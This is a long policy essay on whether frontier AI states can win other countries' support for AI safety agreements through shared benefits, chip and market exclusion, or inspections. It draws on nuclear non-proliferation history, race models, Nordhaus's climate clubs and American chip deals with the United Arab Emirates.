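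The UN also offers every member a voice in talks on civilian AI through its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. Dennis and colleagues had suggested that the dialogue could host negotiations on benefit sharing. At the July 2026 session, TNW reports, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good. The dialogue cannot bind any government, so a seat in it is worth much less than a vote on the ozone fund's committee.

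### Why the offers carry no safety duties

| Offer | Main benefit | What the recipient must do | Known duty to limit dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Training, common standards, open-source AI | Join the organisation | None |
| American AI Exports Program | Chips, models and loans | Buy American packages and obey export controls | None |
| American chip licences for G42 and Humain | Advanced chips | Meet security and reporting requirements | None |
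| Proposed UN fund | Money and training for developing countries | Not yet settled | None |
| Emirati initiative for Africa | AI infrastructure and services | Agree on projects | None |

One reason is that there is no agreement whose terms a donor could require a recipient to follow, such as a limit on training. The United States could still require chip buyers to test large models for dangerous abilities, just as it requires them to protect the chips. It has not done so, which suggests that it cares more about China acquiring the hardware than about what the Gulf states do with it.

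Competition also gives China and the United States a reason to leave safety duties out of their offers, even if each would like all countries to accept them. Both want foreign governments to use their technology and support their standards, and a safety duty would make either country's offer less attractive than the other's. They could avoid this problem by adding the same condition at the same time. This would lower b₀ in the inequality above, because an outsider could no longer get equivalent benefits from the other supplier.

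This could work for chips, since few countries besides the United States, China and their partners could replace the supply. It would be less effective for open models, because governments already have the ones released so far. The joint condition would also require the United States and China to agree on what counts as dangerous training, which they have not begun to do.

Benefits without conditions may still help. A ministry that receives training can implement a treaty sooner, and a government that feels respected may be more willing to negotiate. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with low-risk measures, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications for development goals, while governments discuss more ambitious ones. But benefits that countries already receive no longer give them a reason to join. If the frontier states later want other countries to accept safety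 duties in return for benefits, they will have to offer new benefits or threaten to withdraw existing ones.

### What recipients ask for

Developing countries have mostly asked for the means to build and use AI. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for computing, skills and local companies, with money from governments, businesses and foundations. That is twenty times the target for the UN fund, which would serve the whole world. In July 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for wider access to AI and for governance centred on the UN. It also defended each country's right to set its own rules.

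The South Centre, a Geneva research organisation run by the governments of developing countries, has long made similar demands about other technologies. It favours technology transfer over simply buying foreign products, and it opposes treaty terms that restrict developing countries' choice of industrial policies. A payment for accepting a training ban would meet the demand for technology transfer only if it came as know-how, and the ban itself would restrict the choice of industrial policies.

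Governments that share these positions still differ widely in what they would accept as payment, so a single fund with one formula would suit few of them. Around 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, so for many governments there a power line would be more useful than a discount on chips. India has less use for a grant. It budgeted about $1.2 billion of its own money for a national AI programme in 2024 and has used it to rent more than 38,000 AI chips to researchers and start-ups at under a dollar an hour. It would probably be more interested in a secure right to keep buying chips and a vote on future training limits. The Gulf states can pay for almost anything, but they need export licences.

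Few of these demands concern safety. They include no price for accepting inspections or giving up a large training run, because nobody has yet formally asked developing countries to do either. It is therefore hard to infer from their requests how much compensation they would need. A government that wants $100 million for AI development might accept inspections for much less, or refuse them whatever the payment.

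### When does a condition become coercion?

Some governments and scholars object to attaching any conditions to benefits. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their own interests. They add that anyone who supports benefit sharing for the sake of self-determination would see this as a danger, while some who support it for geopolitical reasons would see it as an advantage. In "Digital colonialism" (2019), the sociologist Michael Kwet argues that American companies' control of software, hardware and networks already gives the United States a form of imperial power over countries such as South Africa. On that view, a gift of American technology deepens these countries' dependence even without conditions, and attaching conditions exploits that dependence.

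Governments sometimes refuse conditional help that they badly need. In February 2026 Zimbabwe ended talks on an American health package worth $367 million over five years. Its government objected that it would have to share health data and biological samples without any guarantee of access to any resulting medicines. An AI agreement that required governments to show inspectors sensitive data, in return for benefits that donors could later reduce, might meet the same objection.

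The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats in his essay "Coercion" (1969). An offer makes someone better off than they would be in the normal course of events, while a threat makes them worse off if they refuse. By this test, a new fund that pays only countries with chip registers is an offer, because a country that declines is no worse off than before. The United States would be making a threat if it stopped selling chips to a country that had always been able to buy them and demanded inspections before resuming sales.

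Nozick's test is harder to apply when people disagree about what a country is entitled to expect. If rich countries owe poor ones a share of the gains from AI, perhaps because models were trained on writing from around the world, then withholding that share until a poor country accepts inspections leaves it worse off than it should be. A donor that considers the money a gift will consider the same condition fair, so the two sides could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the proposal is coercive.

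Donors could avoid much of this dispute by providing basic goods without conditions. A clinic's diagnostic software or a village's internet connection does little to enable dangerous training, and withholding it would punish people who have no say in their government's AI policy. But a recipient could use the chips in a large cluster to break the agreement, which justifies requiring inspections to check how they are used. Even someone who dislikes conditions on aid has reason to accept this requirement, though the same reasoning does not justify every condition a supplier might add.

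If Washington and Beijing both demanded the same inspections before selling chips, it would be harder to argue that buyers had accepted them freely. Kazakhstan can refuse either power's terms today because it can turn to the other. A joint demand would be far more effective because governments could not turn to the other power, but they would resent it for the same reason. Giving those governments a vote on the inspection rules would address part of the complaint, but the two powers would lose some of the control they were trying to keep.

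## Does sharing a technology spread the danger?

A country that accepted inspections in return for chips could later expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Nuclear diplomats have faced a similar problem since the 1950s, when the United States began offering reactors and training to countries that promised not to use them for bombs. Political scientists disagree about whether this aid discouraged recipients from building bombs or helped them do it.

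### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, wrote the exchange into law. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. The roughly 185 other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| II | Members without nuclear weapons | Not to make or acquire them |
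| III | Members without nuclear weapons | To accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounts of their nuclear material |
| IV | All members | To respect an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and to help others use it if they can |
| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith towards disarmament |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections and provides some of the help that Article IV promises. Since 1958 its technical cooperation programme has supplied experts, equipment and training for purposes ranging from cancer treatment to uranium prospecting. The United States is the largest contributor, according to an American official's speech published by New Paradigms Forum. In 2010 the programme spent $114 million on 890 projects, or about $128,000 each.

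Such sums could hardly have persuaded a government that wanted a bomb not to build one. Any IAEA member can apply, so the money did not reward states for joining the NPT either. Pakistan never signed the treaty but had received 166 projects by the early 2010s.

Trade in reactors was a larger reward, and suppliers attached stricter conditions to it. From 1978 the United States exported reactors only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the other main suppliers followed in 1992. But in 2008 the suppliers exempted India, which had tested nuclear bombs and was not in the treaty, so India could import reactors without joining the treaty or accepting safeguards on all its facilities.

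*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes from case studies of the IAEA and its chemical weapons equivalent that agreements use shared benefits to attract members. The case studies show that both bodies offer benefits, but do not test whether governments joined because of them. Many NPT members had no weapons programme to give up and wanted their neighbours to promise not to build nuclear weapons either.

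The disarmament part of the bargain has gone badly. All five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. If the United States and China kept building stronger AI models while asking other countries to hold back, they would face the same complaint as the nuclear powers.

### Did peaceful help lead to more weapons programmes?

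In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries with more of these agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk. India, one of his case studies, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

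Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's own programme from 1972 to 2000, concentrating on projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium mining, fuel fabrication and reactor design. When the number of these projects rose from the average of 0.7 to 4.1, a typical country's predicted chance of having a weapons programme in a given year rose from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country like Iran in 2000, the same increase added 12 percentage points. A former inspector told them that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources the IAEA had helped to develop.

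Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes that sharing a technology spreads the danger, at least for nuclear power. He compared how likely countries with and without power reactors were to start a weapons programme in a given year.

| Measure of a nuclear energy programme | Without one | With one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.25% | 0.17% |
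| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |

The 0.17% represents only one new weapons programme, and the 0.51% only four. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industrial capacity, countries with a reactor running or under construction had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller acknowledges that, with so few cases, the data cannot rule out a modest effect of reactors.

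Miller's explanation is that a nuclear power industry makes a country easier to watch and gives it more to lose. Foreign companies work on its reactors, and inspectors visit them. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power plants, but only 12 made fuel for the most common type of reactor, so most depended on imports that suppliers could stop. Israel, Iraq and North Korea pursued weapons without a nuclear energy programme and hid much of the work for years.

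Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often have hampered weapons work in developing countries. His case study is Yugoslavia, where foreign contacts gave scientists alternatives to working on a bomb at home.

Much of this disagreement comes from what each study counts. Fuhrmann includes agreements with more than twenty countries that never began building a power reactor, while Miller leaves out research reactors and training. Brown and Kaplow find the danger in fuel-cycle projects. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig similarly links the spread of weapons to "sensitive" help, meaning bomb designs or the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. A country that can make its own fuel is much closer to a bomb, and foreign suppliers lack the leverage they would have if it imported fuel.

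The United Arab Emirates accepted such a bargain in its 2009 agreement with the United States, promising not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. It now gets about a quarter of its electricity from four reactors built by a South Korean company. American officials have not always insisted on this promise, and the 2014 agreement with Vietnam contains no binding version of it.

### States that want bombs may also want aid

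These studies have the same selection problem as studies of climate finance, because governments and suppliers choose who receives aid. Suppose that 10 of 100 countries want a bomb. All 10 ask for and receive help with uranium, as do 20 of the others, and five of the 10 eventually start weapons programmes. About 17% of the countries that received aid would have started a programme, compared with none of the rest, even if the aid changed no country's decision.

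Suppliers' choices about whom to help can also distort the apparent effect of aid. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found that suppliers tend to help their allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. Allies under a nuclear power's protection have less need for their own bomb, so helping them would make aid look safer than it is. The bias would run the other way for countries that share a dangerous enemy with their supplier, because they have more need for a bomb.

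Brown and Kaplow used timing to test whether aid causes weapons programmes or whether governments that want weapons seek out aid. Fuel-cycle aid was higher three years before governments started weapons programmes, although the result was only weakly significant. It was not higher three years before they decided to continue existing ones. They conclude that aid probably tempts some governments to begin, while governments already building weapons seek it out. However, a government may want a bomb for much longer than three years before it formally approves a programme. The distinction matters less to a supplier than to a statistician, because aid can speed up a weapons programme even if the government already wanted a bomb.

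Selection also makes it hard to measure what the NPT achieved. Brown and Kaplow found that ratifying the treaty had no significant effect on weapons programmes, but warned that their method did not account for why states join. In "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016), Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating each government's general willingness to join treaties, and found that NPT members were less likely to pursue weapons. This is fairly good evidence that the treaty restrained some governments, but inspections and neighbours' promises not to build weapons may have contributed more to that restraint than help with peaceful nuclear technology did.

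Iran was a party to the treaty and used Article IV to defend its enrichment of uranium. Its centrifuge technology came from a Pakistani black-market network, so withholding IAEA aid would not have stopped it. As Wasil and colleagues recount, an opposition group exposed the secret work in 2002, and UN sanctions followed. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and wider inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA confirmed that it was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits after the United States left the deal in 2018 and ended that relief by restoring its sanctions.

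### When help draws a laggard into a race

Sharing AI could also make the recipient more willing to compete with the giver. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a leader and a laggard that can each deploy a powerful technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard deploys the risky technology only if it catches up. A capable laggard facing a bitter rival may deploy it while still behind.

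A much simpler calculation shows why both hostility and capability matter. Suppose a laggard that holds back is certain to lose the race. Let p be its chance of winning if it deploys early. Winning is worth 1, and losing costs h, which is larger between bitter rivals. Early deployment adds an expected cost of d from accidents, and b is any benefit the laggard receives only by holding back. It deploys early if

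p(1 + h) > d + b.

With d = 0.5, the table gives the chance of winning above which the laggard gambles. The numbers are invented.

| | Moderate rivals (h = 0.5) | Bitter rivals (h = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 33% | 12.5% |
| Payment of 0.4 for holding back | 60% | 22.5% |

Suppose a gift of chips raises a lagging rival's chance of winning from 10% to 20%. A moderate rival would still hold back, but a bitter one would enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. Dennis and colleagues warn of the same effect, based on Stafford and colleagues' model. Adding a payment of 0.4 for holding back would keep even the bitter rival out, provided it believed the payment would arrive.

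Another contender can also make existing rivals less careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much research they do. Adding companies makes each one race harder, as long as the number of companies does not change the danger at a given level of research.

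In Gan's analysis, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%. Dividing the prize more evenly would therefore relieve much of the pressure to race, but giving a new competitor the means to pursue the prize would increase that pressure.

Sharing can reduce racing if the recipient gives up the dangerous technology in exchange for something else. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which a laggard stops pursuing one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when technological leadership is very valuable, it works only if the laggard is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind. A close rival won't stop because it has a good chance of winning, and the leader won't share with a distant rival that poses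 little threat. By this reasoning, China is probably too close to the United States for such a pact and Laos is too far behind, while India and the United Arab Emirates are better candidates.

Each side also needs to see what the other is doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can hold back if the danger is great enough, but restraint is harder to sustain when they can hide new capabilities until deployment. A country that rents time on a leader's cluster is easier to monitor than one that receives the chips.

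Keeping a rival far behind has dangers too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simulated race chose unsafe development more often. Helping them catch up might have made them more careful. But most non-frontier states, unlike these participants, are not already racing. Giving a state like Malaysia the means to compete could create the same pressure the participants faced.

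### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Whether an offer shares power depends on how much it changes the balance of power between the giver and the recipient. A tool that helps nurses diagnose malaria barely changes it, while the weights of the giver's best model, or unmonitored access to that model, would change it a lot. In the inequality above, money or medicine given on condition of restraint raises b, and frontier weights raise p. A credible promise to share the winnings could also lower h, because losing would be less bad.

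There is no sharp line between sharing wealth and sharing power. A few million dollars for clinics would not change the balance of power, but a large, permanent share in the leading AI companies could make a small state powerful. A veto over the release of new models would also give a state power, but it may be safer to give than chips because it would not help the state train a model.

Benefits alone may satisfy a country that is giving up very little. A state asked to close a serious frontier programme has more reason to demand power as well, because it cannot be sure that the benefits will continue. If AI later gave the leading country an overwhelming military advantage, that country could withdraw the benefits with little to fear from the other side. China would take that risk if it closed its programme in return for a share of American profits, whereas Malawi would risk much less by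 accepting free medical software.

As in Roussel and colleagues' game, sharing the winnings can restrain developers before anyone wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from a model in which each developer chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Cutting safety improves a developer's chance of winning, so its rivals cut safety too. A windfall clause, which is a promise to share the winnings, would weaken this incentive, but only for a developer that expects to have to keep the promise.

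### What could be misused, and what could be taken back?

| Benefit | How a recipient could misuse it | What the giver could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Buy chips or pay developers | Stop later instalments |
| Monitored access to a current model | Get help with hacking or weapons that the filters miss, or train a rival model on its answers | Refuse requests and close accounts |
| Older models | The same, with weaker abilities | Close accounts, unless it has handed over the weights |
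| Narrow tools | Little in most fields, but a great deal in some areas of biology and chemistry | Close accounts, if it hosts the tool |
| Chips | Train a prohibited model or run many copies of an existing one | Stop new deliveries, or end access if it hosts the chips |
| Weights of a capable model | Remove the safeguards and use it for anything | Almost nothing |

Money does no harm by itself, but the government that receives it can spend it on almost anything. Restricting payments to named projects helps less than it seems to because, as with climate finance, the government can spend the money it saves on those projects on something else, such as a data centre.

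Monitored access gives the supplier much more control. Dennis and colleagues recommend "structured access", in which users send requests to a model on the developer's servers and cannot freely modify it. The developer can watch for dangerous requests, limit how fast the model runs, and withdraw it if testers find a new danger. Users can still copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

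A supplier could withhold its newest model and share the previous one, which is safer because attackers and defenders have had longer to find out what it can do. But open-weight models follow the frontier so closely that even a year-old model would be a poor reward for signing a treaty.

Narrow tools are usually the easiest to share safely, since a program that predicts crop disease cannot plan a cyberattack. Some are dangerous, however. In "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery," Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022) described altering a drug-design system to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

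Giving a country chips is more dangerous than renting it computing power, because the owner of chips decides what to run on them. A data-centre operator can look for patterns of use that suggest a large training run, and can limit renters to ready-made tools. Dennis and colleagues note that future chips might contain built-in controls, but that these need much more research. Limiting a country to running existing models would not remove the danger, since more computing power lets a model work longer on a problem and lets its owner run more copies.

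Releasing weights is the only option in the table that leaves the giver with almost no control. It is like handing over an enrichment plant, whereas hosted access is like selling reactor fuel. A government that wants independence will therefore value weights and chips most, and may accept hosted access only as a supplement to its own programme.

### The risks of refusing to share

A country that is refused help may seek it elsewhere or build its own programme. In 1946 the US Congress ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, its wartime partner, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Refusal can also give a rival supplier influence. According to CISAC's *Institutions and Organizations*, summarising an article by the historian David Holloway, the Soviet Union took part in the IAEA partly to keep the United States from dominating peaceful nuclear technology. It then supported India and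 other developing countries in opposing safeguards.

Competition among suppliers weakens the conditions they can impose. Miller cites studies that found a "race to the bottom" in nuclear export standards, as sellers relaxed their rules to win customers. The United States and China face the same temptation in AI, but a supplier that drops its conditions to keep a customer still loses the inspections those conditions required.

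Withholding a technology has worked when the countries withholding it had other influence over the buyer. In the 1970s France agreed to sell plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and the United States pressed it to cancel both sales. South Korea gave up its plant in 1976, after American officials warned that it could lose help with its power reactors and damage the alliance that protected it from North Korea. France withdrew from the Pakistani contract in 1978, but Pakistan relied much less on American support and continued to enrich uranium, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

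South Korea's existing civil nuclear programme gave the United States something to withhold. Similarly, a Gulf state whose hospitals and banks ran on American-hosted models would have more to lose from a secret training run than one that had never used them.

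## Could denying chips and markets replace payment?

Instead of paying a country to join, a coalition can make staying out less attractive. In the inequality b + s − c ≥ b₀, a payment raises b, the benefits of membership, while exclusion lowers b₀, the benefits available outside. In the earlier example, where a rival's offer left a state 0.5 better off outside, members could cut off trade worth 0.5 to that state instead of paying it. The ozone treaty combined trade restrictions with a fund, so it doesn't show whether exclusion would be enough without money.

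### The climate club

The best-known model of exclusion comes from the economist William Nordhaus, whose *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposed that members agree on a minimum price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff ignores how much carbon the goods contain, because its purpose is to make countries join. A tariff based on carbon content would barely affect American coal power stations, for example, since the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity.

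The model divides the world into 15 regions, some of them single countries, and each joins only if membership raises its own income. Nordhaus tested four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%.

| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if all regions join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All join with a tariff of 2–3% |
| $25 | 18% | All join with a tariff of 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | A 5% tariff achieves over 90% of the possible gain |
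| $100 | 72% | Some stay out even with a 10% tariff |

No region joined without a tariff. In one example, the price is $25, the other rich countries are members and the United States is deciding whether to join. With no tariff, it gains $7 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining, mainly because it can then impose the tariff on countries still outside.

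The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because a higher price makes joining more expensive but doesn't make the tariff more damaging. Most regions prefer to pay the tariff, and because the club has so few members, few of the regions they export to charge it. Exclusion from an AI agreement would have the same limit. Losing access to chips might persuade a government to register its data centres but not to give up training.

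Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and he would amend trade law to forbid it. Large countries might retaliate anyway. In April 2025, China answered American tariffs with its own tariffs and export controls on rare-earth metals. In the American example, retaliation would have to cancel about 84% of the tariff's effects before the United States preferred to stay out. Other regions have less reason to join. India joined in 53% of all the combinations with a tariff, and South Africa in 45%.

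The model does not compare tariffs with payments because Nordhaus excludes payments, arguing that they make coalitions unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any new division can be overturned in the same way. This is a good reason to fix a payment formula in advance, but a weak reason to exclude payments altogether. Nordhaus himself would exempt the poorest countries from the club's duties until their incomes rose, which is a differentiated obligation.

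Tariffs can also benefit the country that imposes them, which gives members a reason to carry out the threat. In the model, a 1% American tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1%. Chip controls, by contrast, reduce the revenue of the country's own companies. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University reports that China's share of revenue at Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, fell from 43% to 25% in a year. The company's total revenue grew by 6%, so its Chinese sales must have fallen by more than a third. Suppliers lose less when chips are scarce and other customers are waiting, so a threat to withhold chips is most believable during a boom.

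### Certifying countries and closing markets

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose trade restrictions on whole countries. A new International AI Organization would check whether each state regulates its AI companies properly and certify those that do. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling chips to those states.

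A country might be tempted to keep trading with an uncertified partner while others bear the cost of enforcement. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that a state must write the trade bans into its own law to be certified. A member that ignored the bans would risk losing its own market access. States would then have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas enforcement is normally what requires coordination.

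The countries with the largest markets would hold the power in this arrangement. An uncertified India could lose part of its software exports, which exceed $200 billion a year. Its companies could move their AI work to a certified country, hide where they did it, or sell to countries outside the scheme. If enough business were at stake, they would also press the Indian government to seek certification.

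Customs officers would struggle to enforce the broadest version of the ban, because they can't tell by looking at a car part whether an engineer designed it with an uncertified model. The ozone treaty's members abandoned a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. A ban on AI services sold directly from an uncertified country would be easier to enforce, because regulators could check the companies that sell them.

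The plan borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, a group of about 40 members that sets rules against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. In "The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows" (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that a listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. The task force added the United Arab Emirates to the list in March 2022. The country tightened its controls without having to be paid, and it left the list in February 2024. But banks already had to check their customers for money laundering, so the list gave them a reason to be stricter, whereas importers have no comparable system for tracing the AI behind a product.

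Trager and colleagues combine exclusion with benefits. The organisation they propose could monitor companies on behalf of governments that lack the staff, and it or a sister body would share safe AI technology. Free monitoring would be a side payment in kind to a small ministry.

### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Under the agreement, a state could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had confirmed that the state regulated frontier AI properly. A state that failed could try again after changing its rules.

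Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take an active part in the agreement. Belfield notes that many steps in making an advanced chip have only one to three manufacturers, while each export-controlled nuclear-related good has between 6 and 59. The controls would also cover less than 1% of all high-end chips.

An excluded state would keep the chips it already had, but Belfield argues that stockpiles soon lose their value. If newer chips cut the cost of computing by 30% a year, a competitor using them could charge about 34% (0.7³) of the original price after three years. A company that rents out old chips would have trouble surviving, but a government could still use them to train a prohibited model. Even if G42's 35,000 GB300 chips were no faster than H100s, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 20 hours. Exclusion therefore works much better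 against a data-centre business than against a secret project that already has its hardware.

A government cut off from new chips could accept inspections, rent computing power abroad, buy from smugglers or turn to China. Renting from a certified country would do little harm, because the host could watch for large training runs, but buying from China would undermine the cutoff. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agreement at first, so the agreement would send China customers that other suppliers had refused. The threat of a cutoff would be far stronger if China joined those suppliers.

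### What the Emirates got, and what they gave

American export controls are the nearest real test of exclusion, although they aim to keep chips from China and don't require safe AI development. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have limited most countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. The Trump administration cancelled it that May, before it took effect, partly because putting dozens of countries in a second tier would have offended them. The United States has since focused on particular groups of countries, and it has steadily eased its terms for the United Arab Emirates.

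| Date | Access for Emirati buyers | What Washington asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Advanced chips only with a licence | Distance from Huawei and other Chinese companies under American sanctions |
| May 2025 | A promise of many more chips | Investment in American data centres and matching security rules |
| November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips for G42 | Security and reporting requirements |
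| July 2026 | No licence for the government, G42, its affiliate Core42 or eight American companies | American ownership of G42 and Core42 by April 2027 if they are to keep this status automatically |

The 2023 restrictions changed the behavior of G42, the Emirates' main AI company. G42 began removing its Huawei equipment after Washington set the new conditions, according to an article republished by Vandenbroeck. Microsoft's investment may also have contributed, but it depended on the same American approval.

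In the May 2025 deal, the United States asked for more money and fewer changes. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, describes Emirati investment in American data centres and a promise to align security rules. According to CEPA, a Washington research organisation, the White House adviser David Sacks said the Emirates would fund American facilities at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. American cloud companies would also run most of the computing power in the Emirates.

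The rule of 10 July 2026 went much further. It sets no limit on how many chips approved buyers may import, and it makes it easier for them to buy military goods, satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Other Emirati companies still need licences or separate approval.

The official reasons mostly concern what the Emirates had already done. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited their "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. The department also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the rule praises the country's export controls. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* treats the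 chips as a reward for military help.

Promises about the Emirates' future conduct are harder to find. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found no new security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners, which would give Washington more oversight. The rule backs that promise with a deadline, since the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. This condition concerns ownership and doesn't limit what G42 may train.

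The United States also gave up existing controls. Leber and colleagues point out that the old licences restricted Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres, and those restrictions ended with the licences.

Private interests may have influenced the decision. The rule promises favourable review of chip exports involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. This doesn't prove that MGX bought better treatment, but it gives other governments a reason to think that access to chips depends on political connections as well as conduct.

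### Is restored access a payment or a threat?

The result of Nozick's test depends on what the Emirates could normally expect. Licence-free chips were a generous gift compared with 2025, but if the baseline is 2022, before the licence requirement, Washington was mostly returning what it had taken away. Access to military goods was a clearer gain, because Emirati buyers already needed licences for many of them in 2022.

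The same safety condition could therefore be an offer to one country and a threat to another. The Commerce Department currently enforces its licence requirement for the best AI chips only for listed groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other states under American arms embargoes. Saudi Arabia needs a licence, so freer access in return for inspections would improve its position. India can already buy without one, so suppliers would be threatening it if they stopped selling until it accepted the same inspections.

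Whether a state can already buy chips matters less to its decision to accept inspections than to its budget and its resentment. Suppose it values chips at 10, the added safety at 0.5 and the burden of inspections at 3. In either case, it will accept inspections to get or keep the chips. A state that had no chips ends up 7.5 better off, while one that could already buy them ends up 2.5 worse off and has a strong reason to look for another supplier.

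Threats also differ from payments in that they cost the coalition money when outsiders refuse to join, not when they agree. In the earlier example of three donors, twenty outsiders each needed 1.5 to join, and each new member was worth 1.8 to the donors together. Paying all twenty cost 30 and left the donors 6 ahead. If the donors threatened to cut off trade instead, they would lose 2 for each state they actually excluded.

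| Outsiders that give in | Value to the donors | Cost of excluding the rest | Donors' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 13 | 23.4 | 14 | 9.4 |
| 12 | 21.6 | 16 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 18 | 20 | −2 |

The threat beats payment only if at least 13 of the twenty give in. Even if all twenty do, the outsiders' loss of 30 remains, and they bear it themselves as new members. But a threat does avoid the holdout problem, because a state that would have joined anyway gains nothing by pretending to be reluctant.

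If only ten gave in, the donors would do better to drop the threat and resume trade, and the outsiders might expect them to. American policy gives the outsiders reason to think so. A Gulf government that waited from January 2025 to July 2026 saw Washington announce limits, cancel them, sell chips with conditions and then remove most of the conditions for the Emirates. Leber and colleagues expect Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment.

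### Substitutes, smugglers and suppliers who disagree

Chinese chips were a poor substitute in 2025. Just Security, an American legal publication, noted that the first announced use of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 of them. The United States was then promising the Gulf hundreds of thousands of chips. In July 2026, however, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reported that the world's fastest supercomputer, LineShine, runs entirely on Chinese chips. An excluded state would therefore have more reason to wait for Chinese chips than it had a year earlier, although one domestic machine does not show that China can export them in quantity.

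Models are a larger gap in the restrictions. A country cut off from American AI services can download Kimi K3, and President Xi has promised to fund 5,000 AI research projects as part of five years of help for developing countries. The model and the funding would not let the country train a frontier model, but they would make exclusion bearable for a government that mainly wants to use AI.

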